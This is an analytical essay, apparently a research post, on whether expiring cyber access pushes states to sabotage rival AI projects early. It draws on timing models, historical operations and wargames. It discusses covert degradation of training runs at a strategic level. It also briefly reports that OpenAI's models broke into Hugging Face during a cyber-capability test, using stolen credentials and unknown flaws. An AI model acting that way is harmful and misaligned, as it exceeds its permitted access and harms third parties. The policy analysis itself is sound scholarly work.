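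A second route of a different kind changes the calculation more. Suppose the state also has a contact at a supplier, whose 50 percent chance of remaining useful through the quarter doesn't depend on the scan. The chance of keeping at least one route is then 75 percent, waiting gives 4.5 months, and waiting becomes the better choice. A service that expects repeated scans has good reason to invest in such routes. But recruiting an insider or compromising a supplier can take much longer than a quarter, so a state that has only exploits when it learns of the scan can't switch in time.

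The state can also run a similar model on the same software, if it has one. Exploits that its model fails to find are worth keeping, and it can use the others to gain access. A state without such a model has to treat all its exploits as doubtful.

### Who gets the models first

Anthropic's launch partners were nearly all American, but the program later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to qualifying security professionals, in three tiers of access. A US executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates scanning for flaws and prioritizes repairs, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026).

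A state outside these arrangements could end up in the second row of the table, with less durable access to American targets and no greater ability to replace it. The United States can lose access too, because Chinese companies use Linux and many of the same open-source libraries. Any patch that Glasswing produces for this software can also fix a vulnerability that American intelligence was using.

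The gap between American and Chinese models may be short. Rescorla writes that the best Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, have historically been six months to a year behind the leading American ones, and that recent versions are competitive on some tasks. Small Wars Journal goes further, describing two of them, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, as having capabilities like those of Mythos. A state can run such a model on its own computers, where no foreign company can refuse its requests or see what it is looking for.

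Models also differ less at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI cites AISLE's claim that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. A major intelligence service employs people who can write exploits themselves, usually within weeks. China could therefore replenish its stock of exploits before its models match American ones.

Replacing a whole route into a target is harder. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman, which found that Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, once the resources prepared in advance had run out. The article predicts that AI agents will loosen this limit by doing the work of scarce skilled operators. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview improved significantly on simulated multi-step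 attacks in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. A smaller state with few operators and no comparable model would lose its exploits to the same patches and have much more trouble getting back in.

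## When it pays to use access rather than keep it

According to Premise 2, a state that expects to lose its access has a reason to use it sooner. But the state also has a reason to wait, because it will probably lose the access by using it and have nothing left for a more serious occasion.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) formally models the choice between using access and keeping it. In the University of Michigan's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*, Iliev summed up the advice as the less persistent a resource is, the sooner its owner should use it, which is close to the wording of premise 2.

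### A threshold for acting

In the model, the state learns each year how much it could gain by using its access. Axelrod and Iliev call this amount the stakes, s, which might be high in a war and low in a quiet year. The state knows how often each level of stakes occurs, but not what next year's will be. Since it can't choose the stakes, its best policy is to set a threshold T and act whenever s is at least T.

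A high threshold saves the access for important occasions, and a low one gets more use out of it before it fails. The best balance depends on persistence (P), stealth (S) and a discount factor w, which is the present value of a gain of 1 next year. Let q be the probability that the stakes reach the threshold, Pr(s ≥ T), and let G(T) be the average gain in the years when they do. If the state acts, it collects G(T) and keeps its access with probability S. If it waits, it collects nothing and keeps its access with probability P. The value of the access, V, is therefore

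V = q[G(T) + wSV] + (1 − q)wPV

V appears on both sides because access that survives the year is worth as much next year as it was this year. Solving for V gives

V = qG(T) / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. A simpler way to find it is to compare acting and waiting within a single year. Acting is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the state should act when s is at least w(P − S)V. That amount is the expected future value the state loses by using its access. It is small if the access would probably fail anyway, or if using the access adds little risk of losing it.

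Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die, so each whole number from 1 to 6 is equally likely. They set w at 0.9 and assume that using the access halves its chance of survival, so S = P/2. At P = 0.1, a state that always acts gains 3.5 on average, and V is 3.5/0.955, or 3.66, which no other threshold beats. At P = 1.0, the best policy is to act only on a 4, 5 or 6, which gives a V of 2.5/0.325, or 7.69.

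| P | S | Best threshold | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 (always act) | 3.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |

Higher stealth (S) lowers the best threshold for using access, whereas higher persistence (P) raises it. With P fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 when S is 0.1 but only 1 when S is 0.7. Low persistence and high stealth both favor early use, but only low persistence puts a state under use-it-or-lose-it pressure, because it may never get another chance to act. A state with high stealth acts early because it expects to be able to act again.

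Real exploits seem to last long enough to justify some patience. The RAND data imply a yearly P of about 0.87. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks, which would make stealth, S, about 0.31 per year if the risk of discovery is constant. With those values, the best threshold in the die game is 3, so the state would pass up a third of its opportunities.

The highest stakes are also common in the die example, because a 6 comes up every six years on average. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones, which raises the best threshold for acting. Suppose the stakes are 100 in one year out of twenty and 1 in all other years, with P at 0.87 and S at half that. The state should save its access for the exceptional year, even though it has a 71 percent chance of losing the access before it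 ever acts. Acting in ordinary years is better only if P falls below about 0.32.

The US National Security Agency seems to have followed a policy of this kind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, Smeets describes FOXACID, the agency's tool for matching exploits to targets, which Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. The agency saved its most valuable exploits for the most important targets and used less valuable ones where it was likely to be caught.

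However, a government could not just enter its data into the formula. A University of Kent blog post calls the concepts very useful but objects that nobody can measure the variables, and that Axelrod and Iliev never assign them values in their own case studies. The model is better for working out whether a change in P or S favors using the access or waiting than for setting a date.

### Quiet damage to a training run

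Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect covert sabotage to include degrading a rival's training runs in ways that are hard to tell from ordinary failure. Training runs go badly for many innocent reasons, so a developer might not look for an intruder. S would then be nearly as high as P, and a state in the die game would do best to interfere every year, whatever the stakes. Frequent low-level sabotage would therefore be poor evidence for premise 2, because the state would be neither holding its access in reserve as a deterrent nor acting out of haste.

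Stealthier sabotage usually has less effect. Suppose that slowing the run slightly is worth 1 and leaves the access intact with probability 0.7, while ruining the run is worth 4 and leaves the access intact with probability 0.1. With w at 0.9, the slowdown is the better choice if the state values its future access at more than about 5.6. If a rebuild is about to end the access, its future value is close to zero, and ruining the run is the better choice. Perishable access can therefore make sabotage more severe as well as earlier.

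*JP 3-12*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine for cyberspace operations, notes that effects the attacker can reverse may carry a lower risk of discovery or retaliation.

The model treats S as constant, but a developer whose runs keep failing will eventually investigate. Even before then, suspicion can weaken the attack. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models a hidden attack that makes a project look less promising than it is. The target sees distorted evidence about its chance of success and doesn't know whether its opponent can carry out such an attack. In the paper's model, continuing the project means enduring sanctions, so the target gives up if success looks too unlikely.

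Suppose this cost is 30 percent of the value of success, and the attack makes the chance of success look half its true size. If sabotage were impossible, the target would abandon any project with less than a 30 percent chance. If the target puts the probability of facing a capable attacker at only 10 percent, the attack makes it abandon projects with a true chance of up to about 55 percent. If it puts that probability at 90 percent, the figure drops to about 32 percent, because the target largely corrects for the distortion. As the target approaches certainty, the attacker gains nothing but has to continue anyway. If the attacker stopped, the target would keep correcting for sabotage and overestimate its chance of success.

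The attack in this model does no direct damage, whereas a spoiled training run sets the developer back even if they guess the cause. But part of the harm from covert sabotage could come from misleading the developer, for instance into dropping a method that works. That harm can disappear once the developer suspects sabotage, even if the state's access still works. Vićić and her coauthors conclude that states have an interest in hiding such capabilities, which conflicts with the need to make them known for deterrence. Public threats under MAIM would lead developers to suspect sabotage, and a state that foresaw this would have a reason to act early that P does not measure.

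### When the stakes keep rising

An AI project builds on its earlier progress, so sabotaging a rival's project should become more valuable each year as its systems approach the level that a state fears. Axelrod and Iliev leave aside cases in which future stakes depend on present ones, though they consider them relevant over very short intervals.

The rule from the earlier example of a four- or six-month delay still applies to a state that plans to strike once. Waiting is better if P, the chance of still having access next year, exceeds the ratio of sabotage's value today to its value next year. If, for illustration, sabotage were worth 3 now and 6 next year, P would have to exceed 0.5.

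The same rule applies each year. The table extends the example to a case where the value of a strike keeps growing, but more slowly.

| Date of strike | Value if access survives | Expected value, P = 0.95 | Expected value, P = 0.7 | Expected value, P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| In one year | 6 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| In two years | 9 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| In three years | 10 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

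Lowering P from 0.95 to 0.7 moves the best time to strike from three years away to two. So premise 2 is correct that perishable access favors acting sooner, but that doesn't always mean acting immediately. The state should wait as long as the value of a strike grows faster than its access decays.

A state is therefore most tempted to strike early when its rival's progress is slow. If the value of a strike doubles in a year, even the four-part operation described earlier, which has a 0.66 chance of lasting the year, is worth holding. If the value grows by only 20 percent, P has to exceed 0.83 to justify waiting, so the state does better to use the operation at once, provided that sabotage is worth doing at all.

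If P is 0.3 and the state has a 0.5 chance of replacing lost access, it has a 0.65 chance of having access next year. Waiting is then worth 3.9 and is again the better option. Waiting and using the access now would be equally good if the chance of replacement were about 0.29.

Axelrod and Iliev's formula leaves out replenishment. A state that can strike repeatedly also loses less by acting if it can replace lost access. If it does so with probability R, whether or not it has acted, the gap between P and S is multiplied by 1 − R. In the die game with P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, a replacement chance of 0.5 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 2.

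The source of the replacement also matters, because buying exploits can raise R and lower P at the same time. Smeets notes that purchases fill gaps in an arsenal, but a seller may offer the same exploit to several customers. Each buyer then has to worry that another will expose it through careless use, which encourages all of them to use it quickly. According to the CIA documents that WikiLeaks published as Vault 7, the agency had bought four of its fourteen exploits for Apple's iOS.

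Better defenses could lower both. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-assisted monitoring may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. A state that expected this would doubt that it could replace lost access once the monitoring was in place. With P at 0.3 and a replacement chance of 0.1, waiting is worth 2.2, so the state should use its access before losing it.

Sabotage might be worth more later in a project, when the developer has put more computing time and engineering work into it. How much more depends on what the developer can recover. If nothing has been saved, sabotage on day 90 of a 100-day run destroys 90 days of work, compared with ten days if it happens on day 10. If the developer keeps a sound copy from every fifth day and notices the damage promptly, it loses at most about five days in either case. Waiting then gains the saboteur very little, unless the damage goes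 unnoticed long enough to spoil the saved copies or the rival has less time to recover near the end.

A state can also wait too long. Axelrod and Iliev observe, in discussing Stuxnet, that delaying Iran's enrichment program was worth far more before Iran could build a nuclear weapon than it would have been afterwards. The value of sabotaging an AI project could likewise collapse once the rival had the system it wanted. If there is a 20 percent chance of this happening within the year, waiting in the example is worthwhile only if P exceeds 0.625, up from 0.5. The state may then have an ordinary preventive motive to hurry, because it fears the rival's success, even if its access would last for decades.

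States would also have to judge how close a rival was to a decisive advance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China could each miss such an advance by the other or mistake normal activity for a threat. Delaney thinks China would probably notice an American takeoff in time to respond, but that a very fast one could catch it unprepared. A government that doubts its own estimates can't apply Axelrod and Iliev's threshold reliably, because their model assumes the government knows the current stakes.

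### Choosing a date when an attack has lasting costs

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that Axelrod and Iliev define stakes too vaguely, since politicians in a polarized government tend to see high stakes everywhere. They add that the model leaves out what a state loses when its cyber operations are discovered, and so might encourage states to use cyber weapons "early and often". Their example of such a loss is the diplomatic harm to the United States after reports that it had spied on the German chancellor's phone.

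In their version, the state chooses a date τ. It collects gains G(t) for as long as the attack stays hidden and suffers losses L(t), which are negative numbers, once it does not:

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t {E[G(t)]S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)](1 − S^(t−τ))}

The sum covers every period after τ, and E denotes expected value. Paulson and Griffin prove that if gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the state should attack immediately or not at all. Waiting does not increase the gain, and the state may lose the chance to collect it, so delay only reduces the value of a worthwhile attack. If an attack would do more harm than good, the state should not launch it.

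Their formula mistakenly multiplies only the first gain by P^τ, the chance that the weapon survives until launch at τ. If the weapon fails before then, the state can't collect later gains or suffer later losses either. Multiplying every term by P^τ corrects this, and the result still holds if gains and losses are constant.

This now-or-never result holds even when access isn't especially short-lived. If the stakes don't grow, a state that discounts the future should make a worthwhile attack today even if P is 1. A long wait makes sense only if the state expects a better opportunity later, and P determines how much better it has to be. A state that expected retaliation to outweigh the delay it could cause would never attack and would let its access expire.

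Paulson and Griffin then let the gain rise or fall at random. They simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, with P at 0.8 and S at 0.2, and recorded the best step to use the access in each. The last step was usually best when the gain changed by 5 per step, but the best time was typically around the first step when it changed by 50. They infer that great uncertainty about future gains can favor early use.

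That inference is weak as advice, because they picked each date knowing the whole history. A state deciding as events unfold can often benefit from uncertainty by waiting, because it can cancel a strike it no longer needs. Suppose sabotage is worth 3 now, and next year it will be worth either 14 or −2 with equal probability. It will be worth −2 if the project turns out to be harmless, because sabotage would then only invite retaliation. The average is still 6, but the state would strike only if the value were 14, which makes waiting worth 7P. The P above which waiting is better therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.43.

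They also simulated a case in which gains tend to rise, based on China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. The gain rose by 5 with probability 0.8 and fell by 5 otherwise, with P at 0.8 and S at 0.1. The latest possible date was best about half the time. They again chose the dates with hindsight, but the result agrees with the rule for rising stakes. A state can have good reason to wait even if it loses a fifth of its access each year.

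### Giving up a spying position

While a state waits to sabotage a rival, its access can supply intelligence every day, which the calculations so far leave out. Sabotage may end that supply. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine calls this problem intelligence gain/loss. It requires commanders to assess, wherever practicable, whether an attack would compromise intelligence collection, and to consider achieving their aim in another way. The updated doctrine still calls for coordination with the intelligence agencies on this point, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023).

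Agencies don't always agree on whether to keep a source of intelligence. The Washington Post's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010) describes a website the Saudi government and the CIA had set up to uncover terrorist plots. By early 2008, senior American officers believed that extremists were using it to plan attacks on US forces in Iraq. The military shut it down over the CIA's objections, as Gizmodo recounts, and Saudi officials lost a valuable source of intelligence. The operation also accidentally disabled 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

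The intelligence agencies had more success in the later campaign against the Islamic State. In a 2017 account published by Harvard's Belfer Center, former US defense secretary Ash Carter complained that they tended to delay cyber operations or try to prevent them, arguing that the operations would hinder intelligence collection. He wrote that he would have understood this if the access had been producing a steady stream of useful intelligence, but that it was not.

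Carter's complaint fits the rule for rising stakes if the rule also counts the value of the intelligence itself. Suppose sabotage would certainly end the spying, and another year of spying is worth 2 if the access survives. Waiting is then worth P × (6 + 2), so it is the better choice if P exceeds 0.375, compared with 0.5 when the intelligence is worthless. With P at 0.3, waiting is worth only 2.4, so even a productive source doesn't justify it. The value of spying gives a state the least reason to wait when its access is about to fail, because it expects to lose the intelligence anyway.

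Intelligence on a rival's AI project may be worth more than intelligence was in Carter's campaign. A state needs it to judge whether sabotage is necessary, and afterwards to find out whether it worked. A state that loses its foothold in the attack might not learn that the developer had recovered within a week, or might assume the worst and escalate. This is a reason to keep at least one source that the sabotage won't expose, such as a separate foothold or a person inside the company. If the damage passes for an ordinary failure, the state may be able to keep spying through the same foothold.

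Many intruders seem content to watch. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reports that the National Security Agency's operators see adversaries wait quietly inside networks while they gather data. These intruders may be unable to carry out sabotage rather than choosing to hold back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that access good enough for collecting information may not be good enough to create an effect, and that developing access can take significant time. An intelligence service that has only been reading engineers' messages can't respond to news of a rebuild by ruining the training run next week, however strong its reason to hurry.

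## Whether states have hurried: sabotage campaigns and wargames

If expiring access makes governments hurry, some should have carried out sabotage just before they expected to lose access, at a time they would not otherwise have chosen. Speed alone is poor evidence of this, because a state may also hurry when a war begins or when its rival nears success. The table sorts seven operations by what seems to have set their timing. Governments rarely publish their orders, so in most cases the motive is inferred from dates.

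| Operation | How long the access lasted | What seems to have set the timing | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, against Iran's centrifuges | At least 17 months | Iran's progress, perhaps also expiring exploits | Used early, for disputed reasons |
| Attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco | Unknown | Iran's wish to answer Stuxnet | Used because of an event |
| Interference with North Korean missile tests | Unknown | The test launches | Used because of an event |
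| Attack on Viasat's satellite network | Unknown | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Used because of an event |
| Nitro Zeus, an American plan against Iran | Probably several years | The war it was meant for never came | Held in reserve |
| Volt Typhoon, in American infrastructure | Five years or more in some networks | No crisis has come | Held in reserve, partly lost unused |
| Break-ins to Microsoft Exchange servers | About two months | A coming patch | Used because access was expiring |

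### Stuxnet and Iran's reply

Axelrod and Iliev treat Stuxnet as a case of early use. The worm's four zero-days let it load itself from a flash drive, spread between machines that shared a printer, and take full control of a machine. A patch for any of these flaws could have disrupted the attack. They infer that the worm's persistence was low and that this must have pushed its makers to act sooner, but they cite no document or official to confirm that motive.

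The exploits were probably more durable than this suggests. If each had a yearly P of 0.87, as the RAND data imply, all four would survive a year with probability 0.57 and a month with probability 0.95, so waiting another month would have carried little risk. Microsoft didn't patch the printer flaw until September 2010, even though a security magazine had described it in April 2009.

Stuxnet's makers also added exploits over time. The zero-day for flash drives appears only in the 2010 versions, while the 2009 version used a simpler trick to spread from them. Much of the damage at Natanz seems to have happened before the 2010 versions existed. In 2013 the security company Symantec described a still older version, in circulation by November 2007, that attacked the plant's valves. This looks more like a long campaign in which the makers replaced and improved their tools than a single attack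 they had to launch before a patch arrived.

High stealth, which also favors early use, explains the timing at least as well as low persistence does. Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months. It sped up some centrifuges in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them, and it kept the control panel from showing the change. Iran was also installing more centrifuges, which gave the attackers an ordinary preventive motive.

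The 2010 version of Stuxnet is the part of the campaign most likely to have been hurried. It spread much more aggressively than the previous version, escaped Natanz and infected computers around the world. A security firm discovered it that June, which ended the operation. Stuxnet's makers may have lost an easier route into the plant and been trying to get back in. If so, they hurried because they had already lost access.

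It is also unclear how much they gained. Axelrod and Iliev report that Stuxnet temporarily disabled 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges, that Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months, and that the delay was probably about six months. But losing a fifth of a plant for two months reduces output by only about 12 days' worth. Most of a six-month delay would have to come from something else, such as the time engineers spent looking for the fault or a slower expansion of the plant. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, doubted that there was much delay. She found from international inspectors' figures that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown over the period, and judged the 2009 attack neither very effective nor well timed.

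Iran's reply is a clearer example of haste. In 2012 it attacked Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations but not to the systems that run the oil business, which were on separate networks. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev take mistakes in the program as a sign that its programmers rushed, and they suppose that Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. That motive would have been just as strong if Iran's access to Aramco had been permanent.

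### Attacks timed to an event

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's military was among the customers. The attackers had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, though it is unclear how long they had been able to use it. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Its military effect is less certain, because a senior Ukrainian cyber official first called it a huge loss of communications but later said the army had relied mainly on landlines.

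Russia had good reason to hold this access until the invasion, even at considerable risk of losing it, because nearly all of the benefit was available in the first hours of the war. An attack a month earlier would have given Viasat time to replace the modems and Ukraine time to arrange other connections.

The North Korean case is much harder to judge. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that President Barack Obama had ordered the military in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile program. Many launches then failed, including seven of eight tests of the Musudan missile in 2016. But new missiles often fail without sabotage, and the newspaper could not establish how many failures the United States had caused. North Korea tested intercontinental missiles successfully in 2017, so any delay was short. The method of attack is secret, so it is impossible to say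 whether the United States feared losing it. Each launch gave the United States another chance to interfere, and a failed test was valuable whenever it happened.

Two more recent attacks are also relevant, though one is a doubtful example. During Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, a group called Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. It also took about $90 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex and sent the money to addresses that nobody can use. The war explains why the group attacked when it did.

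On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and tried to wipe computers at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Polish officials blamed Russia. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. Security software stopped the attack on the heating plant, where the intruders had had access for months. They may have waited for winter, when an outage would do the most harm. They may also have feared discovery, which would support premise 2, but no public evidence establishes why they attacked when they did.

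None of these attacks targeted an AI developer. An AI company did suffer a serious breach in July 2026, but no state was behind it. According to *Red Kraken*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a popular online AI community, during a test of their cyber abilities. The models combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to reach the test's goal. The incident is relevant to how well AI companies defend themselves, but it didn't involve a government deciding whether to use access or keep it.

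### Access that states kept

Nitro Zeus was an American plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy over the nuclear program failed and war followed. Preparations involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and included placing hidden software in Iranian networks. The United States shelved the plan after Iran and six world powers reached a nuclear agreement in July 2015. The New York Times revealed the plan in 2016.

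American planners had to expect to lose some of this access as Iran replaced equipment. They still did not use it, because an attack on a whole country's power and communications made sense only as part of a war. After the agreement, letting the access lapse did much less harm than using it would have. How much of it survived is secret, so Nitro Zeus may be a case of access lost unused as well as access held in reserve.

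The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon offers a better test because its loss of access became public. CSIS lists communications, energy, transportation and water systems among its targets and notes the assessment that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. Microsoft and American agencies exposed the group in May 2023. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had removed the group's malware from hundreds of routers, and other victims were also hunting for intruders. China could see that it was about to lose at least some of its access, but no disruptive attack using that access has become public.

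This is strong evidence against the simplest version of premise 2, that any state about to lose its access will use it. Attacking American water and power systems in peacetime would have brought China retaliation and little benefit, even if it was about to lose its access. China could also hope to break in again. Researchers reported later in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding its network of hijacked routers.

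The comparison with AI is imperfect, though. A government that fears a rival's AI project gains something from delaying it even in peacetime, as the attackers of Natanz did. Stuxnet and the reported interference with North Korean missiles, both peacetime campaigns that lasted years, are therefore closer analogies than Volt Typhoon or Nitro Zeus. These two campaigns make early sabotage of AI more plausible, but they also suggest that expiring access is less necessary to explain it.

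States may also hold back because they doubt that an attack would achieve enough. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and that most have had only tactical uses. A government that shares this view has less reason to attack before its access expires.

### When a patch was on its way

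The clearest known case of haste before a deadline involved spying. In January 2021, hackers whom the United States and its allies later linked to China's Ministry of State Security were using several zero-days in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. They chose their targets carefully at first, but in the last days of February, shortly before Microsoft released its patch on March 2, they and other groups began breaking into servers indiscriminately. The attacks affected tens of thousands of organizations. Microsoft investigated whether word of the coming patch had leaked.

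The hackers left small programs on the servers that would let them return after the patch had closed the original flaws, and for the most part they did not destroy anything. An attacker with ten exploits and a scan approaching would be expected to do the same. But the rush alerted defenders everywhere, and the FBI later got a court's permission to delete some of the programs from American servers.

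A suspected Chinese group behaved similarly in May 2023, when the security company Barracuda announced a flaw in its email filters that the group had been exploiting since October 2022. Within days the group changed its malware and worked to keep its access to the most valuable victims. Barracuda eventually told affected customers to replace the devices. Again, the prospect of losing access led to more intrusion but no known sabotage.

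The US National Security Agency took a different course with EternalBlue, the exploit that later made WannaCry possible. According to the Washington Post, the agency had used it for more than five years. When the agency learned that its tools had been stolen, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The agency may have used EternalBlue heavily in its last months without outsiders knowing. But it hastened the end of its own access because criminals and rival states could have used the exploit against American computers. A state that depends on the same software as its target may have to do the same.

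### Secret successes and silent losses

Publicly known cases are a biased sample. An attack that shuts down thousands of modems at the start of a war attracts investigators, and governments have reason to announce who did it. Successful covert sabotage may always be mistaken for an engineering failure. Access that expires unused usually leaves nothing to investigate, and the state that lost it has no reason to disclose the loss.

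A hypothetical example shows how far this could mislead. Suppose states obtain 100 routes into important targets. They use 20 in wars and other crises, and 16 of those attacks become public. They use another 20 quietly because the access is about to end, and two of those attacks become public. The remaining 60 routes expire unused, and outsiders hear about three. Haste explains only one in nine of the 18 public attacks, but half of all 40 attacks. Outsiders would also think that one route in seven had expired unused, when the true figure was three in five.

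However, haste may make sabotage easier to detect, because hurried attackers make mistakes, as Iran's seem to have done at Aramco. If so, the small number of known cases is stronger evidence that hurried sabotage is rare.

### A wargame with a perishable exploit

Wargames avoid some of these gaps, because researchers can see every choice and ask players for their reasons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) describes the most relevant one, which had 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and just over half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 15 percent were cyber experts, and a similar share were nuclear experts.

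Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and announced that it had taken control. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Some had an exploit against the neighbor's nuclear command system, some learned that the neighbor had one against theirs, some faced both situations, and some faced neither. The exploit would probably succeed, would stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time, and would be hard to trace at first. Players also read that it was unclear how long the access would last.

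| Team's situation | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Had an exploit and a vulnerability | About half as often | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Had a vulnerability only | None supplied | None supplied | 28% | 0% |
| Had neither | None supplied | None supplied | 28% | 0% |

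More than half of the teams that had only an exploit did not use it in the first scenario, despite the warning that it might not last. Many said they were saving it for later. Others feared nuclear retaliation or unintended effects. Use nearly doubled as the crisis became more dangerous, which fits the threshold in Axelrod and Iliev's model better than a simple rush to use perishable access.

Players who used the exploit most often did so to limit the neighbor's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also considered it less escalatory than a military strike, partly because it was covert. Schneider and colleagues suggest that this exploit was harder to leave unused because exploits are time-sensitive. The game's results can't confirm that, because every team with an exploit received the same wording about how long it would last, so there was no comparison group with durable access.

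The game also had no real penalty for waiting or for acting. Teams faced no live opponent, and the second scenario did not depend on what they had done in the first. Every team had an exploit in the second scenario, whether or not it had used one earlier. Persistence and stealth were therefore both effectively 1, and players who took the handout's warning seriously were responding to a risk that the game did not include.

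Teams that decided to attack faced a different kind of time pressure. The exploit would disable the neighbor's nuclear forces only temporarily, so they had a reason to destroy those forces before they recovered. A short-lived effect can therefore speed up physical attacks, even if short-lived access does not speed up the cyberattack itself. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbor's nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the exploit alone, 19 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes, and only four planned such attacks without it. Over 30 percent of the teams not given an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, which suggests great confidence in cyberattacks.

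The differences between groups are less certain than they look because the groups were small. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 29 teams, so the gap in nuclear alerts between 41 and 28 percent amounts to roughly four teams. About six of the teams with only an exploit launched nuclear attacks.

Testing premise 2 directly would require giving teams the same crisis but telling some that their access will end next week and others that it will last for years. If a deadline raised the share of teams using the exploit from 45 to 65 percent, a study would need about 192 teams, 96 in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. The whole series had 115 teams.

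### Wargames about AI rivalry

Players in AI wargames do act hastily, but they are reacting to a rival's progress rather than to the risk of losing cyber access. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments such as the United States and China, along with other actors in the AI race. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes launched preventive military attacks to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system.

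Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report a similar pattern in *Infinite Potential*, which describes RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities. Participants' recommendations for the US government depended on how much time they thought it had before AGI arrived, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

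CSIS's own exercise, in July 2026, more closely resembled the use of footholds prepared in advance. Members of two US House committees played Washington in a 2027 crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. Each side distributed a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and cargo-scheduling software, and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

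Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. When the American side strengthened its defenses at major transport hubs, the agent attacked the ports again and also targeted commercial logistics software and the companies that run it. In its third move, it targeted the data that the software used for decisions. So when it lost one opening, it looked for another, much as we would expect if attackers can replenish lost access. But the game started after the crisis had begun, so Red Kraken never had to decide whether to use a foothold in peacetime before losing it.

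The agent's behavior is also weak evidence about how China would act. CSIS trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, so its attacks predictably resembled earlier ones. It could not have learned from operations that stayed secret, or from access that China lost before using it.

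## When haste on one side becomes instability between two

Premise 3 holds only if one government's haste or fear increases the other's. A state that hurries to use its access before a network rebuild does not necessarily give its rival a reason to hurry, since the rival may not know that the access exists and it would have rebuilt the network anyway.

### Four reasons to strike

A government can have four reasons to sabotage a rival now, and it may have several at once. Two questions help separate them.

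| Reason | What the state expects | Does the reason remain if access never expires? | Does it remain if the rival will certainly not strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | The rival will become stronger later | Yes | Yes |
| Preemptive | The rival will strike soon | Only if going first has some other advantage | No |
| Use-it-or-lose-it | The means of striking will be gone later | No | Yes |
| Reciprocal fear | The rival may strike because it fears a strike itself | Only if going first has some other advantage | No |

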